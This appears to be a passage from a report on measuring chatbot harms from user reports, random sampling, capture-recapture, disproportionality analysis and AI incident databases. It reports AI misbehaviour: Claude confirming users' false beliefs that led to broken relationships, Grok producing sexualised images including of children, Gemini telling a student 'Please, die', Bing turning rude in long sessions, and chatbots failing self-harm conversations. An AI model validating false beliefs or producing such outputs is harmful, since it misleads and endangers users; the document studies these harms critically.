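If Claude confirmed a user's belief that the neighbours are spying on them, the transcript would look the same whether the user closed the window unconvinced or went next door and started a fight. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential for harm with that of a doctor, who could use their control over prescriptions against a patient's interests but usually doesn't.

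They also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user describing an action based on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 in the sample, and of distorted actions in 0.018%, or about 270. They found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments. Some users had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of beliefs Claude had supported. Most users with distorted beliefs gave no sign of regret.

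Sharma and colleagues consider these rates likely lower bounds, since people who are harmed may never return to tell Claude about it. Their method surely misses cases, but the rates are lower bounds only if missed cases outnumber false positives, and the researchers had tested these classifiers on only a handful of examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false positives would have produced many obviously wrong detections. That would be true of a false-positive rate of 1%, but a rate of 1 in 5,000 would be much harder to notice and could still account for around 300 of the 720 cases.

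The risk also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs, but this assumes that its mix of users and its responses are similar to Claude's.

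### What the feedback data add

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so to look for changes over a longer period, Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025.

Approval was above average for potentially distorting conversations, but not for every kind of actual distortion. It was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice. It was still above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

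The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But it took several months, and a change caused by the new models alone should have been more sudden. Conversations also shifted towards riskier topics, but the rate rose within those topics too, so the shift explains only part of the increase.

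The people giving feedback may also have changed. If better models led to fewer complaints about failed tasks, risky conversations would make up a larger share of the feedback without becoming more common, as can happen with Reddit complaints. Users may also have become more willing to talk to Claude about personal problems. Sharma and colleagues don't choose between these explanations, and their data aren't enough to do so. Anthropic could find out whether the rate is rising in ordinary use by repeating the December sample at regular intervals with the same classifier.

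### Combining reports with a random sample

User reports can still make a random sample more efficient. Suppose users have reported 1,000 of a company's million conversations. Reviewers read all 1,000 and find 300 harmful. They also read 10,000 of the 999,000 unreported conversations, chosen at random, and find 2 harmful.

Each unreported conversation in the sample represents 99.9 conversations, because the reviewers read one in every 99.9. The estimated total is:

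300 + 2 × 99.9 ≈ 500 harmful conversations, or 5 in 10,000

If the company forgot to reweight, it would divide 302 by 11,000 and get 2.7%, about 55 times too high. The general rule is to count each harmful conversation in the sample as one divided by its chance of being selected:

estimated total = sum over sampled harmful conversations of (1 / chance of selection)

Almost all the uncertainty in this example comes from the unreported conversations. Finding two harmful cases at random is compatible with about 24 to 720 among all the unreported conversations, so the million conversations contain between about 320 and 1,020 harmful ones. Reading the reports closely improves the estimate when they contain a large part of the harm, but hardly improves it if users report only 1 harmful output in 1,000.

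Pinterest uses a model, rather than reports, to give each item a risk score. The chance that an item is sampled depends on its number of views multiplied by its score. Dobi and colleagues found that the share of violations in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high as when sampling by views alone, depending on the kind of content. The score affects only which items enter the sample, and a separate AI model labels each one as breaking the rules or not.

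A bad risk score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it, because the reweighting cancels out the uneven selection. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the score in a simulation, the interval became 63% wider but the average error stayed below 0.3%. Relying too heavily on the score widened the interval more. In another simulation, the most extreme setting made it almost three times as wide as the recommended setting did, because a violation with a low score then has a tiny chance of selection and counts as a huge number of cases if it is sampled. Every item also needs some chance of selection, since no weighting can recover a group the company never samples.

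Dobi and colleagues report that the measured rate of violations on Pinterest correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Pinterest isn't a chatbot, and they don't publish the strength of the correlation, but even confirmed reports were evidently a poor guide to how much harmful content people saw there.

### Estimating the total from two overlapping channels

A company can also estimate how many cases it has missed by comparing the cases it found in two different ways. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a new catch is marked.

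For a chatbot, the two catches might be user reports and a classifier, with reviewers confirming every case from both. If reports find A harmful conversations, the classifier finds B, and C appear in both, then:

estimated total = A × B / C

Suppose users report 200 harmful conversations, the classifier finds 500, and 50 are in both groups. The classifier found 50 of the 200 reported cases, or 25%. If it finds 25% of all cases, its 500 must come from a total of 2,000:

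200 × 500 / 50 = 2,000

The company has seen 650 different cases (200 + 500 − 50), so about 1,350 remain unseen. That estimate has a margin of error of roughly 440 either way, because the size of the overlap depends partly on chance.

The formula assumes that the two channels are independent, meaning that the classifier is as likely to find a reported case as an unreported one. This usually fails because some harms are easier to recognise than others. Suppose the conversations actually include 500 blatant harms and 3,000 subtle ones:

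| Kind of harm | Actual total | Reported by users | Found by the classifier | In both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 500 | 100 | 200 | 40 |
| Subtle | 3,000 | 100 | 300 | 10 |
| Together | 3,500 | 200 | 500 | 50 |

The bottom row has the same numbers as the example, but the true total is 3,500 instead of 2,000. Both channels are better at finding blatant harms, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Applying the formula to each kind of harm separately gives the correct totals, 500 and 3,000. In practice, analysts can separate harms only by differences they know about.

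Dependence becomes stronger if the company trains its classifier on reported conversations. The estimate will instead be too high if users mostly report wrong medical facts and the classifier mostly detects insults, because the overlap will be small. An overlap of 10 instead of 50 would raise the estimate from 2,000 to 10,000. The calculation leaves out harms that neither channel can detect, such as a persuasive false answer that nobody checks.

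A random sample solves the independence problem because reporting a conversation doesn't affect its chance of being selected. If reviewers read a random 1% of all conversations in this example, they would find about 35 harmful ones, of which about 2 had been reported. They could estimate the total number of harmful conversations without the overlap, by multiplying 35 by 100. The overlap would also let them estimate the reporting probability, about 6% here, but with only two reported cases that estimate would be very rough.

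### An outside estimate of Grok's sexualised images

Outsiders usually can't sample a chatbot's outputs, but xAI's Grok posted images publicly on the social network X. In January 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, used these posts to estimate how many of the images were sexualised. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period beginning on 29 December and scaled the results up to the 4.6 million that Grok had generated.

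The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the calculation. CCDH classified 12,995 of the 20,000 images (65%) as sexualised, which gave an estimate of 3,002,712 in total. It identified 101 as sexualised images of children, which gave an estimate of 23,338.

Both totals are approximate. If the sample was truly random, chance alone gives a range of about 2.97 to 3.03 million sexualised images and about 19,000 to 28,000 sexualised images of children. Both ranges also depend on the figure of 4.6 million. If that figure is 10% too high, the estimates are also 10% too high.

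CCDH used AI to help classify the images. A false-positive rate of 0.5% would hardly change the 65% estimate, but it could produce about 100 false cases among 20,000 images, as many as CCDH counted for children. The estimate for children therefore depends on how carefully people checked the individual images, while the 65% estimate depends more on what counts as sexualised.

Two other analyses show how much the definition and the group counted can matter:

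| Analysis | Images examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000, from 29 December | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| The New York Times | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | 1.8 million of more than 4 million, or under 45% |
| AI Forensics | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |

The New York Times (2026) used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. heise online's *Analyses* describes the newspaper's total as conservative. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed*, the source of the figure from the European non-profit AI Forensics, found that 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. Images of women in minimal attire were therefore about 43% of all the images, close to the newspaper's share. The periods and definitions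 differ, so the agreement may be partly luck, but much of the gap between 1.8 and 3 million probably comes from who was counted.

A more serious objection is that CCDH's total can't be read as the number of images made without the subject's consent. An image classified as sexualised could show an invented person, or someone who had asked for a picture of themselves, although Heise online calls the images "deepfakes", which implies that they show real people. The 65% is also a share of the images that Grok produced, so it doesn't show how often Grok refused a request. Images that people made privately in the standalone Grok app would not have appeared in a sample of public posts.

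These objections would not reduce the estimate to a few cases. Three analyses using different methods found that a large share of the images were sexualised or showed people in minimal attire. Even if only one in ten of the images in CCDH's estimate showed a real person without consent, there would have been about 300,000 such images in 11 days.

### What logs leave out

A conversation log contains only what the user and the chatbot wrote, so a reviewer can miss a harm that depends on anything else. A recommended dose may be safe for most people but dangerous for a user with kidney disease who never mentioned it. Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation separately, so they couldn't see a dependence that developed over fifty conversations that each looked ordinary. Logs also don't show what happened to someone else after the user followed the chatbot's advice.

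Outsiders can rarely check a company's estimate, because they can't draw their own sample of private conversations. Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions, so another company could apply them to its own chatbot, but independent researchers can't re-rate the same 1.5 million conversations. Dobi and colleagues explain Pinterest's method in detail but keep the rates for sensitive content confidential.

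Even public posts can be hard to study. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, from researching sexualised AI images made without consent. An outside auditor would need privacy-protected access to a random sample of conversations and enough human-labelled examples to measure the classifier's false-positive rate.

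## Comparing report counts between products and over time

Comparing two report counts requires less information than estimating a harmful-output rate from one count. If users of two products are equally likely to report a harm, the unknown reporting probability cancels out of the comparison.

Drug regulators also don't know how many harms go unreported, so their standard method is to compare the mix of reports about one drug with the mix about others.

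### Disproportionality analysis

This method, called disproportionality analysis, compares how large a share of reports one kind of harm makes up for one product and for others. In an invented AI example, a company has received 800 reports about a new model and 6,000 about its older models:

| | Self-harm advice | Other harms | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | a = 40 | b = 760 | 800 |
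| Older models | c = 60 | d = 5,940 | 6,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the new model's share of self-harm reports by the older models' share:

PRR = (a / (a + b)) / (c / (c + d)) = 5% / 1% = 5

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (40 / 760) / (60 / 5,940) ≈ 5.2

The two are close when the harm makes up a small share of the reports.

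Regulators call a result that deserves investigation a signal. A common rule requires at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the four counts are from what they would be if both shares were equal, and chance alone pushes it above 3.84 about 5% of the time. Here it is about 78. Another common rule requires the whole 95% interval for the ROR to be above 1. The interval is:

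ROR × or ÷ exp(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d))

This gives about 3.5 to 7.8, so the example passes both tests easily.

The thresholds are low on purpose. If the company had received only 60 reports about the new model, and three of them concerned self-harm advice, the PRR would still be 5 and chi-squared about 9. Three relatives who each reported the same conversation could produce that signal. An analyst who checks 50 kinds of harm for 20 products makes 1,000 comparisons, and some will pass the thresholds by chance. The next step after finding a signal is therefore to read the reports.

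### What cancels out

This works because, by the identity from the first section, a model's self-harm reports and its other reports are both proportional to its total usage. Dividing one by the other cancels that total, so the company doesn't need to know how much people used either model.

If users report all harms more readily for one model than another, that difference also cancels out. For example, if a more visible button doubled all reports about the new model, 80 of 1,600 would concern self-harm advice, which is still 5%. If users report self-harm advice half as readily as other harms for every model, that difference cancels out exactly in the ROR but only approximately in the PRR.

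The PRR also depends on the rate of other harms. Suppose people had 100 million conversations with the new model and 100 million with the older ones. The new model received a third fewer self-harm reports (40 instead of 60), but its PRR is 5 because other complaints fell much further, from 5,940 to 760. A high PRR can mean that a model gives more self-harm advice or that it has improved at everything else.

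Publicity about one kind of harm from one product makes the comparison misleading. Suppose that without any news coverage, 8 of 768 reports about the new model would be about self-harm advice, roughly the same share as for the older models. A widely read story then makes users five times as likely to report such advice from the new model. The count rises to 40 of 800 and the PRR to 5, although the model hasn't changed.

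Publicity can also hide a real problem. If a story about the new model's invented facts brought in 4,000 more reports, self-harm advice would make up 40 of 4,800, or 0.8%, and the signal would disappear. If enough reports arrived before the story, repeating the analysis with only those reports is a useful check.

The FDA, the US drug regulator, warns people who use its side-effect data that "Rates of occurrence cannot be established with reports". It lists publicity and how long a product has been on the market among the things that affect whether someone reports an event. The FDA moved its drug reports to a new database in March 2026, and visitors must accept a disclaimer before using the public dashboard. *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, from the Association of Immunization Managers, quotes the disclaimer, which rules out using the data alone to establish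 event rates, track changes in them or compare them between products.

Regulators still use the reports because they can reveal problems that nobody was looking for. FDA slides describe them as especially good for events that seldom happen without the drug, and as less useful for comparing drugs in the same class. Rival chatbots are much like drugs in the same class, so ranking them by number of complaints is a poor guide to their safety. Reports of depression among chatbot users are also harder to interpret than reports of a bizarre instruction that only a chatbot would have given, because depression is common anyway.

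The method also misses some serious problems. IntuitionLabs gives the example of the heartburn drug ranitidine (Zantac), which was withdrawn in 2020 after laboratory tests found an impurity, not because of a statistical signal in the reports.

### Why a count rises over time

The same identity applies to one product in two periods:

growth in reports = growth in usage × growth in the harmful-output rate × growth in the reporting probability

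Suppose reports rise sixfold in a year while usage triples. The remaining factor of two could come from the product, from its users' willingness to report, or from both:

| Change in reporting probability | Implied change in harmful-output rate |
|---|---|
| None | Doubled |
| Doubled | None |
| Quadrupled | Halved |

Usage data alone can't show which row is right. In *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* (2021), Leitzen, Dubrall and colleagues found that annual reports of side effects in Germany rose from 3.1 per 100,000 children in 2000 to 19.4 in 2018. The amount of medicine prescribed per insured child rose by only about 8% between 2004 and 2018, so greater use doesn't explain the sixfold rise in reports.

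Leitzen and colleagues suggest changes in reporting duties as one explanation, like the European rule that probably caused the 2018 jump described earlier. The shift from serious to non-serious reports fits this explanation. In 2007, serious reports outnumbered non-serious ones by more than ten to one, but in 2018 there were twice as many non-serious reports as serious ones. The legal definition of a side effect also widened in 2012 to include overdoses, misuse and medication errors.

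### The growth of AI incident databases

Incident databases can grow partly because AI gets more media scrutiny, though people often cite their growth as evidence that AI is becoming more harmful. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that entries in the AI Incident Database grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had more entries than all of 2024. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the rise partly reflects more media scrutiny.

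The trends for different harms have the same problem. Entries about misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while those about malicious uses such as scams had grown eightfold since 2022. AI systems may have discriminated less in 2025, but journalists may also have moved on to newer stories.

The number of entries also depends on how each database collects and groups reports. By mid-2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor had 9,218. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, and 123 named people had sent in 84% of its submissions, so its growth could slow if a few dozen of them stopped contributing. The OECD monitor collects news automatically and groups articles within a four-day window, so an article about a lawsuit that appears a week after the original story can become a separate incident.

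*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined these two databases with a third, removed reports without actual harm and merged duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents, of which 6,129 came from the OECD monitor, a third fewer than the monitor's own count a few months earlier. The paper also found that the companies that made or deployed the systems had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, so the totals mostly show what journalists and volunteers noticed.

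### Chatbots and self-harm in 2024 and 2025

The estimate of 4 million bad conversations, in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it, covered US users in 2025. To separate growth in harm from growth in use, Mengesha and colleagues compared that year with 2024, using both incident databases and their own estimates:

| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
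| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left in the OECD monitor after cleaning | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated at-risk conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated bad conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |

Harm appears to have grown six- to tenfold based on the raw number of entries, but many entries don't describe an incident. Of the 12 entries in the AI Incident Database for 2025, only six concerned individual people. Of the other six, three described safety tests in which chatbots gave bad responses, and three were general accounts, such as a warning from the American Psychological Association.

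Trying to count the harms within each entry made the comparison between years less reliable. A language model estimated the total at 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two of the general accounts, one of which was about OpenAI's own estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

Individual cases tripled in both databases, from two to six in one and from one to three in the other, but these counts are too small to show a trend. If such cases were equally likely in both years, at least six of the first database's eight would still fall in 2025 about one time in seven. The databases probably share some cases, so their agreement adds little evidence.

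Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of weekly US chatbot users by taking the 18% of ChatGPT's weekly users who live in the United States and scaling that number up using ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic. They got about 34 million users for January 2024 and 243 million for December 2025. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had an at-risk conversation each week, the rate OpenAI had estimated for ChatGPT users.

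Based on OpenAI's published test results, they assumed that chatbots responded badly in 60% of at-risk conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Adding up the months gives the totals in the table. Bad conversations grew by a factor of about 1.7 and at-risk conversations by a factor of 3, so the average failure rate fell from 60% to about 33%.

Their framework sorts such results into four categories:

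| | Harm per at-risk conversation rises | Harm per at-risk conversation falls |
|---|---|---|
| More at-risk conversations | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Fewer at-risk conversations | Concentrating | Receding |

The self-harm estimates fall under "Mitigating". Mengesha and colleagues tested this classification by simulating errors in the four estimates, assuming that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each estimate of at-risk conversations by a factor of 1.5. The result was Mitigating in 58.6% of simulations, Escalating in 9.8%, and too close to classify in 31.6%.

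### How well the "Mitigating" verdict holds up

The 58.6% is how often the verdict stays the same under errors whose sizes the researchers chose themselves and describe as rough, not the probability that chatbots became safer. The calculation doesn't test whether the failure rates reflect real conversations, which matters more because the whole improvement comes from those rates.

OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests don't represent average traffic, but they can still help compare models, because a better model should usually do better on hard cases. However, how a company selects those cases can exaggerate the improvement. For its related tests on mental health and emotional reliance, OpenAI used cases that its existing models weren't yet answering ideally.

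A test built from an old model's failures can exaggerate how much a new model has improved. In an extreme case, suppose both models fail in 2% of at-risk conversations, but their failures are unrelated. If the company tests them only on conversations where the old model failed, the old model fails 100% of the test and the new one about 2%, even though users are no better off.

OpenAI's other results suggest a smaller improvement than the 87% reduction in failures, from 60% to 8%, that Mengesha and colleagues assumed. Clinicians who compared responses to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October 2025 model than from GPT-4o. If GPT-4o failed 60% of the time, a 52% reduction would leave the newer model failing about 29% of the time.

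The 65% reduction OpenAI estimated for real traffic is better evidence of an improvement, but it is relative to the August 2025 version of GPT-5, so it doesn't cover 2024. Suppose the failure rate stayed the same until the end of September 2025 and was 65% lower after that. At most about 4.7 million of the year's 12 million at-risk conversations happened in those last three months, so the average failure rate for 2025 would have fallen by no more than 26%, instead of 44%, and the number of bad conversations would have at least roughly doubled.

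Extending the estimate to other companies adds more uncertainty. ChatGPT's share of use fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so by the end a large part of the estimate concerned chatbots that OpenAI hadn't tested. If 40% of at-risk conversations in 2025 took place elsewhere and other chatbots continued to fail 60% of the time, the overall failure rate would have been 44% and the number of bad conversations 5.3 million. The verdict would still be Mitigating. But if all real failure rates were a tenth of the test rates, an increase from 6% to 10% in other chatbots' failure rate would have been enough to cancel out ChatGPT's improvement.

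Mengesha and colleagues point out that most of the best-known suicide cases involve teenagers, and that services with invented characters are popular with them. Character.AI, the largest of these services, had 45 million monthly users in 2025. The average wouldn't show whether its chatbots had got worse while ChatGPT improved.

An error in the 0.15% figure would matter less. OpenAI published it in October 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues applied it to all 24 months. If the true share in 2024 was half as large, at-risk conversations would have grown sixfold instead of threefold. The number of bad conversations in 2024 would also be halved, so the failure rate would still fall from 60% to 33%.

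Yearly totals also don't show changes within each year. Under the researchers' assumptions, there were about 31,000 bad conversations a week in January 2024 and about 29,000 in December 2025, because a lower failure rate had offset a sevenfold increase in users. The yearly total still rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, mainly because use grew for seven months before the assumed failure rate dropped. These assumptions imply that weekly bad conversations peaked in summer 2025, so the higher total doesn't mean the problem was still growing at the end of that year.

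The number of at-risk conversations almost certainly grew, because chatbot use grew so much. ChatGPT's failure rate plausibly fell, but how far it fell, and whether other chatbots' rates fell too, is mostly guesswork.

The same method gives a firmer answer with better data. Mengesha and colleagues also applied it to self-driving vehicles in the United States, where companies have to report certain crashes. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated miles driven rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. In 91% of simulations, the trend was classified as Mitigating. For deepfake scams and AI-enabled cyberattacks on banks, they found the trend unclassifiable.

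### Correcting for use, delays and publicity

Some researchers have tried to correct the incident counts themselves. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrow methods that health agencies use when they have incomplete case counts. Three of them also worked on the self-harm study. They aim to place each kind of incident in one of six phases, from no known cases through rapid expansion to rare and under control. Their model makes three corrections:

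- Reporting delays. Incidents can take months to reach a database, so recent months look quieter than they were. If 60% of past incidents had arrived within three months, and the database shows 12 incidents from three months ago, the corrected estimate is 12 / 0.6 = 20. For self-driving vehicles, the average delay was 170 days.
- Usage. For self-driving vehicles, the model uses the miles that companies report to California. Nobody counts how often people make deepfakes, so it uses the number of stars that users of GitHub, a site for sharing software, have given to eight deepfake tools.
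- Publicity. The model uses Google searches for "deepfake" to estimate how many of the reported incidents are due to public attention.

The substitute measures used for deepfakes are weak. GitHub stars show interest among programmers, but many people make deepfakes with commercial apps and have never visited GitHub. Searches for "deepfake" may rise because journalists are writing about old cases or because there are more victims. If there are more victims, correcting for searches removes part of the real increase. In the corrected data, the lasting rise in deepfake incidents begins in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. This result held when Abraham and colleagues varied several of the model's settings, but it depends on stars and searches being reasonable substitutes.

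California requires companies to report collisions involving self-driving vehicles, which allows a rare test of the AI Incident Database. Abraham and colleagues compared these mandatory reports with the database from 2019 to early 2025. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, or at most 0.20 after allowing for a delay of up to six months. The phases based on the two sources agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

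Part of the mismatch is unsurprising, because companies must report minor collisions that no newspaper would cover. The database also had no incidents in most months and never more than four, and counts that small would correlate weakly with almost anything. But an analyst with only the database would have missed most of the changes visible in the mandatory reports. Chatbot harms have no comparable mandatory record, so nobody can check whether the databases track them any better.

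Correcting for miles driven didn't produce a clear trend either. The rate per million miles appeared to fall between December 2020 and November 2024, but the decline could have been due to chance (p = 0.27). Abraham and colleagues conclude that their model can't determine the phase on its own and that experts should interpret its results. Those experts would supply much of the information missing from the counts, such as where companies were expanding.

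### An insurance index of incidents and usage

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, compare incidents with usage across the whole industry. The lead author works for a company that insures AI systems, and the paper argues for expanding such insurance. It uses two indices, each an average of several series that start at 1 in 2023:

| Index | What it includes | Value in 2025 |
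|---|---|---|
| Incidents | AI Incident Database entries, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on banned accounts, removed content and similar measures | 3.77 |
| Usage | ChatGPT and Gemini users, ChatGPT messages, text processed by AI models, and business spending on them (counted twice) | 19.26 |

Dividing the growth factor for incidents by the growth factor for usage gives 0.196, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% in two years. Trout and colleagues recalculated this change 45 times, leaving out one or two of the data series each time, and found a fall in 44 cases. In the exception, only the companies' own figures remained in the incident index, and Trout and colleagues attribute the result partly to missing data for 2023.

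This test shows that the result doesn't depend on one unusual series, but it can't rule out a bias that affects most of them. If a harm became 80% less likely to appear in the incident index, the ratio would fall by 80% even if AI systems were as harmful per use as before. Trout and colleagues themselves suspect that, in the AI Incident Database, growing under-reporting outweighs the effect of greater media attention.

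The paper also acknowledges that the incident index mixes actual harms, unproven legal claims and misuse that companies prevented, and that three yearly values are too few to establish a trend. Measured usage grows faster than the number of times someone deliberately asks an AI system for something, because newer models process far more text to answer the same question and Google's figures include AI that runs automatically in its search engine. The data support the paper's conclusion that usage is growing substantially faster than incidents, but they don't show that each use has become safer.

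One comparison in the paper uses incident and usage figures from the same company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of the two fell by about 12%, while the industry-wide ratio fell by more than half per year on average. OpenAI may have become better at finding violations, so the true rate may have fallen by more than 12%. But the moderation figures mostly count content that breaks the rules, including what users upload, so they are a poor measure of how often ChatGPT gives a harmful answer.

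## Testing whether a vocal minority has found a real fault

Report counts rarely show whether a particular complaint is right, but an investigator can test the complaint itself. Many complaints about AI systems come from a vocal minority, a small share of users who produce most of the complaints about an issue. Their small number isn't evidence for or against them, because a real fault and a false rumour can produce the same pattern. If a fault appeared only in Hungarian, or only after an hour of conversation, a few users would complain loudly and a large majority would notice nothing, as would happen with a false rumour.

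Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so nearly any of them will occasionally produce a terrible reply. A real fault is a repeatable tendency to produce bad outputs under some condition, such as a particular model version or kind of conversation. An investigator can look for one in six steps:

1. Check that the reported output is authentic.
2. Check that the reporters are independent of one another.
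3. Look for something their conversations share, such as a model version, feature, language or length.
4. Rerun the prompt many times.
5. Look for a mechanism that would produce the failure.
6. Run the same prompts on a control version that lacks the suspected fault.

The cheap checks come first, since there is no point in rerunning a prompt that nobody ever typed.

### Authentic outputs and independent reporters

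*Google Gemini sends threatening message to student* (2024) reports that on 13 November 2024, a student in Michigan who was doing homework asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, about the difficulties older adults have in earning an income and received a reply that included "Please, die". Google told CBS News that the reply violated its policies and that it had taken action to prevent similar ones.

Google's statement settles the first test, because Google holds the logs and had no reason to confirm a policy violation if the message was fake. Outsiders don't often get such an admission. If a service lets users share a link to a conversation on the company's own site, the link is better evidence than a screenshot, because it is harder to forge and usually includes the earlier messages.

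Google called the message an example of the "non-sensical responses" that language models sometimes give, but its statement included no rate or cause. In CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, the student's sister recalls people with technical knowledge telling her that such things happen all the time, and adds that she had never heard of anything so malicious. Nobody in this exchange had measured how often Gemini did this. One confirmed reply could be a freak accident or a sign of a fault that affects many homework conversations. Google could have searched its logs for similar replies, but it didn't mention a search in its statement.

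When more than one person reports a failure, the investigator has to find out how many discovered it independently. Suppose 40 people report the same failure. If each found it without having heard of the others, that is strong evidence of a pattern. If 39 of them copied the prompt from the first person's post and got the same result, they have shown that the failure is easy to reproduce, but not that anyone encounters it in ordinary use. If they only reposted the first person's screenshot, there is still only one case. The dates of the original conversations help distinguish these possibilities. They are more useful than the dates of the reports, which often follow publicity.

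### What the conversations have in common

Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of testers in February 2023. After a week, 71% of users had given the AI-written answers a thumbs-up, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*. But some users were getting strange replies, and Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* describes Bing as going off topic or being rude in long conversations.

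These cases all involved long conversations. Microsoft found that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or reply in a tone the company hadn't intended. It suggested this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft added that provoking the wrong tone took a lot of prompting, so most users wouldn't encounter it.

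The 71% approval rating and the complaints were compatible. According to Microsoft's next post in *The new Bing & Edge* series, the vast majority of users found their answer within five turns, each consisting of one question and one reply, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. A rating drawn mostly from short exchanges was unlikely to reveal a fault that begins around the fifteenth question. Internal tests hadn't revealed it either. In a later post, Microsoft said it had limited chats because of "a handful of cases" and that its own testing wouldn't typically include such long sessions.

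To find out whether a shared feature matters, an investigator has to compare complaints with ordinary use. Suppose a company has 40 complaints, of which 30 come from conversations with 50 or more messages, while 1% of all conversations are that long. The odds of a long conversation are 30 to 10 among the complaints and 1 to 99 in general:

(30 / 10) ÷ (1 / 99) = 297

Long conversations are therefore about 300 times as likely as shorter ones to lead to a complaint. They contain more replies that could go wrong, but a conversation of 50 messages has only about ten times as many as one of five, so length alone would account for a factor of about 10. Disproportionality analysis compares reports with other reports, but this calculation needs usage data broken down by conversation length, which usually only the company has.

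A feature shared by the reports may only be correlated with the real cause. The people who held two-hour conversations with Bing probably included many who were trying to make it misbehave. To separate the effect of length from that of provocation, Microsoft could have run long, polite conversations and short, hostile ones, and counted the bad replies in each.

### Rerunning the prompt

If an investigator runs a reported prompt 300 times and gets no bad reply, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 1% for that prompt. This is enough to reject a claim that the chatbot "always" gives the reply. It can't rule out a failure that happens once in a million runs, because the chance of seeing such a failure in 300 runs is only 0.03%. The investigator would need about 3 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

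Even a one-in-a-million failure can happen often in a popular product. ChatGPT users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in 2025, so if one reply in a million went badly wrong, there would be about 2,600 such replies a day. Someone who posted an authentic transcript of one might find that nobody could reproduce it. Failure to reproduce a reported output therefore doesn't show that the user made it up.

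When reruns produce failures, they give a rough failure rate. Three bad replies in 300 runs suggest a rate of 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%. This count should exclude the reporter's original failure, because the investigator chose the prompt for having failed. The same problem arises if the investigator tries 30 versions of a prompt, picks the one with the most failures and publishes its rate. Luck will have contributed to that result, so the chosen version needs fresh runs.

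The reruns also have to recreate the conditions of the original conversation. Pasting a user's last question into a new chat would not have reproduced the fault in Bing, which depended on earlier questions. Saved memories, account settings and the date can also matter. Because users phrase the same question differently, running 30 realistic variants ten times each is usually a better test of ordinary use than running one wording 300 times.

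Twitter's bias test of its image-cropping algorithm was too small. From 2018, the algorithm chose which part of a photo to show in the timeline by predicting where people would look first and centring the preview there. In autumn 2020, users posted examples in which it had picked white people over Black people, and men over women. Twitter replied in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) that its tests hadn't shown racial or gender bias. It had combined two faces in one image, recorded which one the algorithm selected, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups.

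Twitter then tested the algorithm on a larger dataset and published the results in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). An unbiased algorithm would choose each group 50% of the time. The results differed from that as follows:

| Comparison | Difference from 50% | Group favoured |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black people | 4 points | White people |
| White and Black women | 7 points | White women |
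| White and Black men | 2 points | White men |
| Women and men | 8 points | Women |

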